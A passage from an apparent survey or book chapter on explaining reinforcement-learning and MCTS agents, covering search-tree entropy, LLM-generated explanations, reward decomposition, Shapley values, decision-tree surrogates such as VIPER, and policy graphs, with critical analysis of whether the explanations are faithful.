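The first sum measures how evenly the search divided its visits among the actions at this node. It is 0 if one action got all the visits, and log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, if seven actions got equal shares. The second sum adds the entropies of the subtrees, each weighted by its share of the visits. With 75 visits to action A and 25 to action B, the first sum is 0.81 bits. If the subtree under A has an entropy of 0.5 bits and the one under B has 2.0 bits, the total is 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.69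 bits.

Computing the entropies takes little extra work because MCTS already carries each result back up the tree to update visits and values, and the program can update the entropies at the same time. Only the nodes on that path change, so the extra work per simulation grows with the length of the path and the number of actions at each node. A deeper subtree tends to have a higher entropy simply because it contains more decisions, so the program has to estimate the entropy per move to compare two actions. Branches differ in depth, so Bustin and Goldman calculate an upper and a lower bound for the entropy per move.

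Their examples use a self-driving car. If the entropy under the chosen action is lower than under the others, the car might explain that the algorithm is more confident about the choices that follow this action. If the entropy is higher, the car might explain that the action keeps many options open. A developer could also have the car offer explanations only when the entropy is low.

Entropy is a doubtful measure of confidence in a network-guided search, though, because visits depend on the prior as well as the values. In the earlier example, where A had a prior of 0.9 and B had the higher value, the first sum at the root is 0.81 bits after 100 simulations and 0.84 bits after 1,600. An explanation based on these numbers would indicate about the same confidence both times, even though the search favors A after 100 simulations and B after 1,600.

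Bustin and Goldman also use entropy to prune the tree. They try to remove subtrees so as to maximise

H(tree) − β · log₂|A| · (number of nodes),

where |A| is the number of available actions and β sets the price of keeping a node. A tree with N nodes has up to 2^N possible sets of removals, far too many to check. Their methods therefore go through the tree node by node and try every subset of that node's children. With seven driving actions there are at most 128 subsets per node. At a chess position where the search has tried 30 moves, there would be over a billion.

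They tested four versions on simulated driving, with trees of about 100 nodes. When the car was merging from a ramp, the mildest setting of one version removed 35% of the nodes and raised the entropy by 4%. The harshest setting removed 64% of the nodes overall, including 85% of those under the most visited action but only 15% of those under the second most visited.

This is a problem because the user probably wants to know about the chosen action. The formula also penalizes forced lines, in which each position has only one sensible move. Such a line has almost no entropy but uses up nodes, so removing it improves the score. This applies even to a forced checkmate, which is the clearest reason for a move that a search tree can contain. Bustin and Goldman present the pruned tree as raw material for explanations, but their experiments measure its size and entropy, not whether it still contains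 what the decision depended on.

### Explaining games that nobody has described

Baier and Kaisers's events are specific to each game, and somebody has to define them. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, want explanations that need no such knowledge. Their program runs in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, many of them little known. It takes its material from enhancements to MCTS, which are extra statistics that developers add to make the search stronger:

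- MAST records a move's average result over all simulations, whatever the position.
- NST does the same for short sequences, such as a move and the reply to it.
- GRAVE counts every simulation in which a move occurs later on, as though it had come first.
- Score bounds track the best and worst results still possible from a node, given the finished games beneath it.
- Proof numbers estimate how much work it would take to prove a win or a loss.

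These statistics can put a move in context. In one Breakthrough position, the program recommended a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning. Three other moves had clearly better MAST averages, but the recommended move had a much higher NST score than any of them. A player could infer that the move is often poor but works well as a reply to what the opponent has just done.

A Gomoku example shows how the same approach can mislead. The generated text describes the position as balanced, yet it lists 89 of the 221 possible moves as highly likely wins. It recommends K12, with a 54.91% chance of winning, but adds that M14 is better by 45.09%, which would make M14 a certain win. The search spent 1,111 of its 4,671 simulations on K12, leaving an average of about 16 for each other move, so M14's perfect record probably comes from a few lucky simulations. The text attributes the choice of K12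 to M14's slightly lower GRAVE score and doesn't mention the sample size.

Score bounds and proof numbers would work just as well in an agent with a value network, because they rely only on finished games inside the tree. When the program reports a proven win in two turns, as it does in another Breakthrough position, the rules guarantee that win whatever the network estimates. MAST, NST and GRAVE would work less well because, without rollouts, they would mostly average the network's own estimates, and only for moves inside the tree. They would belong in an explanation of what caused the agent's move only if the search had used them.

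### Which explanations people preferred

Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, asked 22 people to rate different explanations of MCTS decisions. SameGame is a puzzle in which the player removes groups of same-coloured blocks, and removing n blocks at once earns (n − 2)² points. The explanations cited search statistics, features of the board, or both. A statistical explanation might be that a move had the highest maximum score, 1,481, and that the algorithm had evaluated it 3,307,849 times. One that cited the board might be that the move left larger clusters of one colour. The explanations also differed in scope: some covered only the position after the move, some compared it with the alternatives, and some followed the expected sequence of moves. The average ratings for usefulness, out of 5, were:

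| Scope | Search statistics | Board features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the move | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Comparison with alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Expected sequence | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

People found board features much more useful than statistics, and comparisons more useful than descriptions of a single position. The study had only 22 participants, 18 of whom were experts in AI. Each type of explanation appeared with only one board, so the boards may explain some of the differences.

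The preferred explanations are not the most faithful. The search chose moves by the scores its simulations reached, and the explanation program picked out the larger clusters afterwards. The clusters and the scores were partly related in this case, because the rollouts favoured building large groups. A value network might respond to clusters or to something else.

Sironi and colleagues also wrote one deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad features as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against an alternative. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, higher than any of the purely statistical explanations. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking the reasons. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that ratings cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

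### Turning a question into a formula

Event counts and board features can be used to answer questions that a programmer anticipated. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives users more control over what the program looks for. In the paper's transit service, MCTS assigns each trip request to a vehicle, and the explanations are for dispatchers who know about passengers and routes but not about search. A dispatcher fills in a question template, for example to ask whether a certain passenger will arrive late. The program translates the question into a formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for statements about branching futures. It then checks the formula against the search tree and puts the result into an answer template.

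CTL formulas combine letters for branches with letters for time. A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one branch", while G means "always" and F means "at some point". So AG(passengers ≤ seats) means that the vehicle is never overfull on any branch of the tree, and EF(late) means that the passenger is late at some point on at least one branch.

The check gives only true or false, and a single bad node makes an AG formula false, so the program also records how large each violation is. In one example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 pm. According to the answer, the algorithm simulated about 150 possible futures, and the vehicle was late in about 10% of cases. The delay ranged from 19 to 27 minutes and averaged 23, mainly because the vehicle would make about four other stops first.

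These numbers matter because a formula's true-or-false result can mislead on its own. An and colleagues translate the question about lateness as AG(late) in one place and AG(on time) in another. If the passenger is late in 10% of the futures, both formulas are false. A dispatcher who saw only "false" could conclude from the first formula that the passenger will be on time, and from the second that the passenger will be late.

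To answer a question such as "Why not the green vehicle?", the program checks whether the alternative would break any constraints or earn lower rewards. If the tree doesn't cover an option, the program runs another search. In a survey, 82 people rated these explanations above two baselines for understanding, satisfaction, completeness and reliability.

In a hybrid agent, the two answers about the green vehicle would deserve different amounts of trust. "It would be overfull" is a fact about a simulated state, and it holds whatever the value network estimates. "It would earn less" may depend on those estimates. "In every future" would apply only as far as the tree extends, so the program would miss a delay that occurs after the point where the network's estimate replaces simulation. The program also couldn't check MuZero's hidden states this way without a decoder, because they contain no labelled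 seats or arrival times.

### Language models as narrators

Templates restrict what people can ask. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. The language model only handles the questions and answers, and MCTS still makes the decisions.

The language model first sorts a free-form question into one of 26 types and writes the matching logical expression. Ordinary code then evaluates the expression on the tree. Some questions need a fact from one node, some need an average over many nodes, and some need a CTL comparison of two branches. The language model then puts the results into words. For general questions about the service or about MCTS, it uses a knowledge base of about 3,000 words.

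The test used 620 questions, each run three times. An, Wang and colleagues wrote a reference answer for each question and scored the explanations with FactCC, an automatic check of factual consistency. On the first attempt, GPT-4o scored 42.31% by itself, and the framework with a GPT model scored 72.12%. For Llama 3.1, the score rose from 25.77% to 67.88%. More than a quarter of the framework's first answers still failed the check. The GPT comparison may mix two models, because the paper describes the framework as using GPT-4, not GPT-4o. The Llama comparison doesn't have this problem and shows the larger gain. Both language models are now old, and current ones would probably do better with or without the framework.

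Experts also have to define the framework's question types, its variables and the code that evaluates them, and revise these when the planning problem changes. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) drops the logic and gives the language model the recorded tree statistics directly. The model, Llama 3.3, first identifies which state, action or path the question is about. A separate step checks whether the tree contains enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the search runs more simulations from the relevant node, and the language model writes its answer from the expanded tree. The evidence check still relies on hand-written rules and a human.

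Lu and colleagues tested this with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes and often slides in the wrong direction. The rules were right every time about whether the tree had enough evidence, but the language model identified the action being asked about only 15 times. The researchers then checked whether each explanation mentioned the agent's choice, the risk and, where relevant, the action the user had asked about, and 15 of the 21 passed every check. With so few questions, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. Some individual counts also differ between the paper's text and its table.

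One printed answer shows what these checks can miss. The user asks why the agent chose to move left, and the answer gives these figures:

| Action | Average value | Risk in the data list | Risk in the prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | −0.733 | 58.4% | not given |
| Down | −0.789 | 78.4% | 34.1% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

According to the prose, the agent rejected moving down because of its high risk, 34.1%. But a risk of 34.1% would make down by far the safest of the three, which is a reason to choose it. The explanation makes sense with the 78.4% from the data list. Checking only whether the answer mentions risk would not catch this error. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for being long and for leaving out one of the available actions, but not for this contradiction.

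A template would have avoided this mistake by putting the same stored number in both places. A developer who prefers free-form answers could use ordinary code to check every number in them against the tree. That check would not show whether risk was the reason for the choice. MCTS normally chooses by visit count or average value, and the explainer may add a separate risk figure only as a description. The average values in the answer favour moving left, but only by 0.028 over moving right.

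None of these tests checks whether the values at the leaves of the tree are right. Lu and colleagues allow these values to come from either rollouts or a trained network, and their checks treat both the same way. An answer passes if it correctly repeats a value, even an inflated one. A perfect account of KataGo's search during the ring attacks would have passed while repeating inflated values. To test the leaf values, researchers would have to play on from those positions and compare the results with the network's estimates.

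## Can a value estimate be broken into parts that mean something?

The value estimates at the leaves of a network-guided search tree are numbers such as 0.84, with no explanation attached. Designers can make them easier to understand by training the network to output several quantities that people understand and computing the value from those. Researchers have mostly developed such methods for agents that take the action with the highest value estimate, without a search.

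### One value for each kind of reward

Designers often put a reward together from separate items. The mail robot's reward combines points for delivered letters, for time lost charging and for running flat. A standard network learns only from the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), keep the items apart. Their network learns one value Qc(s, a) for each kind of reward c, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum:

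Q(s, a) = Σ Qc(s, a).

Here are the parts for the robot at the junction, with one letter to deliver and a 30% chance of running flat if it doesn't charge first:

| Kind of reward | Charge first | Deliver now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered letters | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Charging time | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Running flat | 0 | −15 | +15 |
| Total | 2 | −8 | +10 |

The totals show only that charging first is better by 10. The last column shows that it is better mainly because it reduces the risk of running flat, and that the charging stop lowers its value. This is a contrastive explanation, and the user can pick any available action as the foil (the action to compare against).

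The parts make sense together only if they all describe the same future. Updating a part during training requires assuming a next action, and Juozapaitis and colleagues use the action with the highest total. An earlier method, HRA, updated each part using the next action that was best for that part alone. In a small grid world with gold bars and treasure, the HRA agent reached the square below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. The parts showed that it did this because taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while after walking into the wall, the "gold" part could still predict a trip to the gold and the "treasure" part could still predict the treasure.

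Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their method converges to the correct parts, but only for agents that store every value in a table. For neural networks, their evidence is experimental. In the grid world, where they could calculate the true parts, the errors fell to nearly zero.

Another agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Its reward included shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide learning, such as points for being close to the landing pad. The parts of the value estimate, unlike the total, showed that shaping rewards determined almost every decision, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

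*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) extends the method to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a separate value estimate. In these agents, the parts explain the value estimate but explain the action only indirectly.

### The fewest reasons that settle a comparison

A reward with a dozen items produces a dozen differences, which is too many for most users. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose the robot prefers the north corridor to the south, with these differences:

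- fewer collisions: +0.30
- less battery use: +0.05
- later arrival: −0.10
- more noise outside classrooms: −0.08

The disadvantages add up to 0.18. The first advantage is 0.30, which outweighs them by itself, so the robot can answer that it went north to avoid collisions. To find the set, a program adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds that of the disadvantages.

A second set lists the disadvantages that make every reason in the first set necessary. In the original example, it contains only the late arrival, because one disadvantage is enough to show that the robot needed some advantage. If the collision advantage were only 0.15, it would not outweigh the combined disadvantages of 0.18, so the first set would also need to include the battery advantage, which brings the total to 0.20. The second set would then contain both the late arrival and the noise, because 0.15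 would outweigh either one alone.

### When there is only one reward

Reward decomposition doesn't help much in chess or Go, where the only reward is the result of the game. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, let designers choose any features of the future, whether or not they earn rewards. One network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate after an action if the agent then plays as it normally does. A second network computes the action's value from these predictions alone, so any preference between actions must come from differences in the predictions.

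The first network learns from the features that actually occur, and the second learns from the rewards. The rewards never adjust the first network directly, which presumably helps keep its outputs as forecasts of those features rather than an arbitrary encoding of whatever leads to high reward.

The most complex test was Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built inside StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in each. Players buy buildings that produce soldiers, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. If no base has fallen after 40 waves of soldiers, the player with the weakest base loses. One agent used 17 features: the damage that each of three types of soldier would do to each of the four bases, which base would be weakest at the end, and whether the game would last all 40 waves.

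The user sees a bar for each predicted feature under each action, and a second chart of how much each feature contributed to the preference. The combining network doesn't simply add its inputs, so Lin and colleagues calculate the contributions with a method called integrated gradients, which gradually changes the predictions for the rejected action into those for the preferred one and records how strongly the value responds to each feature along the way. The contributions add up to the difference in value, so a program can also extract a minimal sufficient explanation from them. In one position the agent preferred building in the top lane to spending everything on the bottom one. The chart attributed this to the network's prediction that enemy soldiers called Immortals would do 80% damage to the agent's top base if it spent everything on the bottom lane, and almost none if it built in the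 top lane.

Over 10 training runs each, Lin and colleagues' agents were statistically indistinguishable from standard ones at balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and did as well or better in Tug of War. The 17-feature agent won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with. But the features have to carry enough information. An agent that had the same 17-number bottleneck but wasn't trained to predict the features consistently failed to learn the game.

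### Where the agent will go, and when the rewards will come

Designers can have the agent record which states it expects to visit instead of choosing features. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) train a "belief map" H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing the results gives Q(s, a).

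Yau and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably recover such a map from the values after training. In their example, two routes from the start are each worth 2. The agent's value for the start is 2 whichever route it expects to take, so the route can't be inferred from the value. The program therefore has to update the map during training, each time it updates a value. This doesn't change what the agent learns or how well it performs, but it takes more memory. They divided the pole-balancing task into 162 states with two actions each. An ordinary table needs 324 values, and a full set of maps needs 324², or about 105,000.

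The user sees a heat map of the states the agent expects to reach. In blackjack, an agent trained on too little data stopped drawing cards too early, and its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Simulating the agent's future games would not have revealed this error, because a simulation shows what will happen rather than what the agent learned to expect.

When the map and the agent's values are stored in tables that start at zero, they agree exactly throughout training. With neural networks, this agreement is no longer guaranteed, and the map comes from a second network that plays no part in choosing actions. Yau and colleagues consider the method best suited to small problems. For larger ones, they suggest predicting human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

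Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, divide the value by time. Their network predicts each of the next N rewards separately, plus one number for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. Rewards lose 5% of their value with each step of delay, so the two routes have similar values, 3.52 and 3.26. The separate predictions are quite different:

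- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

The drone can now explain that both routes collect 4 points but the lower one pays sooner.

To build such an agent, developers widen the network's output and give each predicted reward its own training target. Towers and colleagues started with trained agents for three Atari games and retrained them in this form. With N at 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (up from 387 for the originals), 1,444 in Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (up from 2,433). Training ran about 10% fewer steps per second.

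The user sees a chart of expected rewards over the coming steps. In Space Invaders, it showed a reward every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks for the first two and blurred ones after that. In the submarine game Seaquest, comparing firing with waiting showed the same reward arriving slightly later, with no lasting difference. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) uses a language model to turn such predictions into plain sentences for people who can't read the charts. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) also explains an action by a sequence of expected outcomes.

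Splitting a value estimate by time step, into a list of expected rewards, suits games with frequent rewards. In Go, the list would contain zeros until the end of the game, so a user could see when the agent expects to win, but not how.

### Dividing the estimate among features of the present

A user may also ask which features of the current situation raised the estimate. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a team's result among its members. A member's Shapley value is the change in the result when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) analyses the case where the members are features of a state and the result is a value estimate. The features' Shapley values then add up to the difference between the estimate when all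 the features are known and the estimate when none are known, and the latter is the average estimate over the states the agent visits.

One of their examples is a grid with four squares, where the best action is always to go north. The value of going north is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. Someone who doesn't know the agent's position would predict 8.5, and learning that it is in the lower row lowers the prediction to 8. The row's Shapley value is therefore −0.5 and the column's is 0. But the agent would go north even without knowing its row, and would get the same return. The −0.5 explains a prediction of the return, but not the agent's behaviour or how well it does.

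A feature can also affect what the agent does and still get a Shapley value of 0. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value estimate is always 0 and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. This includes the two squares with the opponent's marks that force the agent to block.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions. In one example, a car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although the route to the left is equally short. The sign explains the behaviour but has no effect on the outcome. The distance printed on the sign may help someone predict how long the trip will take, even if the car ignores it. For a value estimate at the end of a search tree, the prediction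 is the right thing to explain, because the search uses the estimate as a prediction. It would be a mistake to present that explanation as the reason for the move.

The answer also depends on how the program fills in unknown features. Suppose the mail robot's network gives 0.9 for a blue carpet and 0.6 otherwise, and ignores the students. Suppose also that half the corridors in training had blue carpets, and those were exactly the empty ones. With neither feature known, the estimate is 0.75, which leaves 0.15 to divide between the two features when the corridor is empty and the carpet is blue. Beechey and colleagues mainly fill in unknown features from states that fit the known ones. An empty corridor then implies a blue carpet, so each feature gets 0.075, and the user would wrongly conclude that the network responds to the crowd. Filling in the carpet independently correctly gives it the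 full 0.15 and the crowd nothing. But this can also feed the network combinations that are impossible in the real environment, and its outputs for those may mean little.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about estimating the values instead. *ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to the policy's output, so it explains the choice of action rather than the value estimate. Developers can apply Shapley values to an existing network without retraining it. But on a Go board the features are individual points, and learning that one stone contributed 0.03 is hardly more useful than learning that the upper left corner mattered.

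### Carrying the parts through a search tree

MCTS averages the values at the leaves, and an average of sums equals the sum of the averages. So if the network splits each leaf's value into parts that add up to it, the program can average each part separately up the tree, and the parts at every node will still add up to that node's value.

In Tug of War, a player can win by destroying the top base, by destroying the bottom base, or if the opponent has the weakest base after 40 waves. Only one of these can happen, so their probabilities add up to the chance of winning. A network could split a leaf's value of 0.84 into 0.71, 0.11 and 0.02, which a user could read as "likely to win by destroying the top base". If three simulations end at this leaf and one ends at another with parts of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.02, the node above them has the average value of 0.78, made up of 0.58 for the top base, 0.18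 for the bottom base and 0.02 for the third route. A user can compare two actions in these terms at any depth.

The agents that Lin and colleagues built already predict which base will be weakest at the end, but they combine their predictions with a network that doesn't simply add them, so the value of the average prediction can differ from the average value. A search program would have to calculate the contributions at each leaf relative to a fixed reference, then average them.

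Predicted features could also recover some of the information lost when a search stops using rollouts. In the Connect Four example, the program counted how often the opponent completed a diagonal in its rollouts. A value network that predicts this event could supply a similar percentage, although it would be a forecast rather than a count. The percentage would help explain what caused the move only if the agent used it to compute its values.

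Splitting a value estimate into parts leaves the action proposals as a single unexplained weight for each action. When the agent chose action A after 100 simulations because of its prior of 0.9, action B had the higher value estimate. Splitting the values into parts would have given good reasons for B, even though the agent played A.

### Parts that add up and are still wrong

An explanation can be wrong even when its parts add up exactly to the total. If we moved 20 points of the difference in the mail robot's table from running flat to delivered letters, the differences would become +23, −8 and −5. They would still add up to +10, and the robot would still charge first. But the explanation would now be that charging leads to more deliveries despite a greater risk of running flat. The agent acts only on the total, so its behaviour would not reveal the error.

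Training can produce errors of this kind. Towers and colleagues found that if they trained their network only on the sum of its outputs, the individual outputs did not converge to the expected rewards, so each output needs its own target. In the spacecraft task, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the HRA agent gave large positive values to penalties. They traced this error to the training procedure, which had amplified small errors from early in learning. The decomposition made the error easy to see, because a penalty can never be positive.

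A further problem with integrated gradients is that the same difference can be divided among the inputs in several ways that all add up to the total. Suppose the value is x times y, and the preferred action changes x from 1 to 2 and y from 1 to 3. The value rises by 5. Integrated gradients assigns 2 to x and 3 to y. Changing x first and y second would assign 1 to x and 4 to y. Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions account for the whole difference, so both explanations are sound by their definition.

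Researchers can check the predictions by letting the agent keep playing and comparing the predictions with what happens. Lin and colleagues found small errors by the end of training, but they used situations from the agent's own play. Unfamiliar situations are harder. In one pole-balancing test, the cart was close to the right end of its track. The agent correctly pushed it left, and the explanation cited the cart's position near the edge. The researchers then mirrored the situation, putting the cart close to the left end, and the agent still preferred to push it left. The explanation now cited the angle of the pole, and the researchers concluded that the agent had not learned how important the left edge was. The second explanation was useful because it exposed a bad reason, but a user had to know enough to recognise it as bad.

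Designers also decide which reasons an explanation can contain when they choose its features. In a game against an unfamiliar opponent, the 17-feature Tug of War agent had plenty of money but bought only one building and lost its bottom base. The reason shown in the chart was damage the agent expected to do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues inferred that the agent was saving money for that attack, but none of its 17 features recorded money. A larger version with 131 features included the economy, but its training was less stable.

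Even a well-chosen part of a value estimate is still the output of a network. Suppose the mail robot predicts few collisions in the north corridor because the carpet there is blue. "I went north to avoid collisions" would faithfully describe how the robot compared the routes, and it would be more informative than 0.9, but it would omit the carpet's effect on the prediction.

### Correct answers that the agent does not use

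Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, builds a network with a separate module for each kind of question. One module marks the squares the agent could reach within a given number of steps, another estimates distances, a third compares goals, and a fourth chooses actions. The modules share the layers that process the state. In small grid worlds with obstacles, Zakershahrak trained the network on control alone, on questions alone, or on both:

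| Training | Overlap of predicted and true reachable squares | Average distance error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control only | 0.72 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 2.1 | 0.82 |

A perfect overlap is 1. The network trained only on questions answered them almost perfectly but acted badly. Training on both questions and acting kept most of the accuracy but lowered the return somewhat.

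The specialised modules accounted for much of the accuracy. Removing them lowered the overlap by 0.18 and the return by only 0.04. The tests covered only deterministic grids of up to 32 by 32 squares, where a program can compute every correct answer for training, and such answers would not be available in a busy corridor.

A network can therefore answer questions about the world correctly without using those answers well when it acts. If a warehouse robot answers that it can reach the loading dock in 20 steps, and the module is accurate, its supervisor can rely on that as a fact about the warehouse but can't conclude that the robot turned left because the dock was within reach. Training penalises some contradictions between the modules' answers, such as calling a square reachable in 20 steps and placing it 30 steps away, but the action module doesn't have to base its choice on those answers.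 To make them reasons for the choice, a developer would have to compute the action values from them, as Lin and colleagues do with predicted features.

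## Can readable rules take over from the network that proposes actions?

To explain the action proposals as well as the values, developers could replace the network that proposes actions with something people can read, such as a decision tree or a list of rules.

Readable rules can take over from the network, at least in part, in three ways. Developers can train a network, fit a readable surrogate that imitates it, and let the surrogate act. They can leave the network in control and use the surrogate only for explanations. Or they can make readable rules the agent's policy from the start and use a network to help find them. In a survey of work up to 2024, Saulières counts 34 papers that fit a surrogate to a policy and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. The agents in the experiments below act without a search, so they take whatever action they propose.

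### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, with an action at the end of each path. The obvious way to build one is to record the trained network playing and fit a tree to its choices. A good network rarely reaches bad situations, so the recording contains few of them. As soon as the tree makes a mistake, it has to choose actions in states that its training data didn't cover.

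An older algorithm, DAgger, solves this by letting the student play while the network supplies the correct answers. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improve on it with an algorithm called VIPER, which also considers how much each answer matters. It repeats four steps:

1. The current tree plays several games. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
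2. The network labels every state in those games with the action it would take there, and the program adds them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. The program draws a training set from all this data. It picks each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the network's value for the state and its value for the worst action there.
4. It fits a new tree to the training set.

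For the mail robot at the junction, charging first is worth 2 and delivering now is worth −8, so the state's weight is the difference, 10. In a wide corridor where keeping left is worth 5.0 and keeping right 4.9, the weight is 0.1. The junction therefore counts a hundred times as much, and the tree is more likely to choose the right action there. After the last round, the program keeps the best tree from any round.

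Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The network worked from screen images and won every point. VIPER's tree worked from a few numbers describing the ball and its own paddle. It also won every point, using 769 nodes (counting both questions and final actions). The tree produced by DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

They also used a simpler version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. An automatic proof tool then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree. The tool then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never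 loses, but they could not prove the same of the network.

When the tree is in control, its path of questions produces the action. Its explanations are therefore faithful to the acting agent, even if the tree copies the network poorly and plays badly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that trees extracted in this way perform poorly when no tree can approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

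### Why 95% agreement can mislead

Judging a surrogate by how often it chooses the same action as the network can be badly misleading. Bastani and colleagues showed this with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In a version with 20 decisions, the network goes left 19 times and then turns down a side passage, which earns 63 points. The right end of the corridor is worth 62.5 points, and the left end is worth nothing.

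A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network on 19 of the 20 decisions, or 95%, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with the network on all 20 and earns 62.5. VIPER addresses this problem by giving the decisive state more weight.

Weighting does not help when two agents take the same action for different reasons. The mail robot's network relied on the blue carpets that marked the empty corridors in training. Suppose a developer fits a tree that can test for crowds but not carpets. The tree will choose the same corridor as the network every time, so agreement is 100%. But the tree's explanation for going north, that the corridor was empty, is false as an account of the network, which relied on the carpet.

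### Explaining the network with a graph of its behaviour

If the network stays in control, a surrogate can explain it falsely wherever the two differ. One such surrogate is a policy graph. The designer chooses predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the pole is falling to the left". States in which the same predicates hold become one node of the graph. The program then records how often the agent takes each action from each node and which node it reaches next.

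People can use the graph to find out what the agent will do in a situation, when it takes a certain action, and why it did not take a certain action. To answer the last question, the program looks for similar nodes where the agent usually takes that action and lists the predicates that differ.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, tested whether such answers are true of the network by building a second agent that acts on them. At each step, this agent looks up the current node and takes the action the graph gives as most likely. When balancing a pole on a cart, the first version often dropped the pole. The graph had no predicate for a pole that leans but stays steady because of the cart's motion. The researchers added one, and the agent improved. They note that human judges reading the explanations might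 have missed the gap.

They then compared five ways of choosing actions, using 105 networks with different amounts of training. A run succeeded if the pole stayed up for 200 steps.

| What chooses each action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The network | 78.65% |
| The graph | 78.16% |
| The network or the graph, picked at random each step | 72.95% |
| The network or a random action, picked at random each step | 5.54% |
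| Random actions only | 0% |

The third row is better evidence than the second, because two agents could both balance the pole with incompatible strategies, but switching between those strategies would probably make it fall. Even so, the match was loose. When the network and the graph agent faced the same starting situations, the correlation between how much each moved the cart was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation for the motion of the pole was 0.55. Climent and colleagues conclude that the explanations roughly describe the network's general strategy but may be wrong about a particular run, which is usually what users are asking about when they ask "why this action instead of that one?"

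Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, repeated the test with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. One type of graph agent always took the network's most frequent action, and another chose actions in the proportions recorded from the network. The first type scored higher than the network in two of the five kitchens but did badly in a third, where the second type nearly matched the network. The researchers recommend the second type for explanations because it followed the network's behaviour more consistently. Scoring higher than the network is a warning sign, since the graph is supposed to describe the network, including its mistakes. In a kitchen where the cooks had to cooperate, the graph agents did well only if the predicates included the partner's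 position.

*Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), by Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, adds goals. The user proposes one, such as docking when the battery is low, and the program calculates from the graph how likely the agent is to achieve it from each state. If turning left raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.9, the program can give getting closer to docking as the reason for the turn. It attributes the goal to the agent only when the probability is above a threshold set by the user. This makes guesses about an agent's goals testable, but a likely outcome need not be a goal. If every route to the charger passes the coffee machine, the calculated probability of passing the coffee machine will be at least as high as that of docking.

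### Rules that a network helps to find

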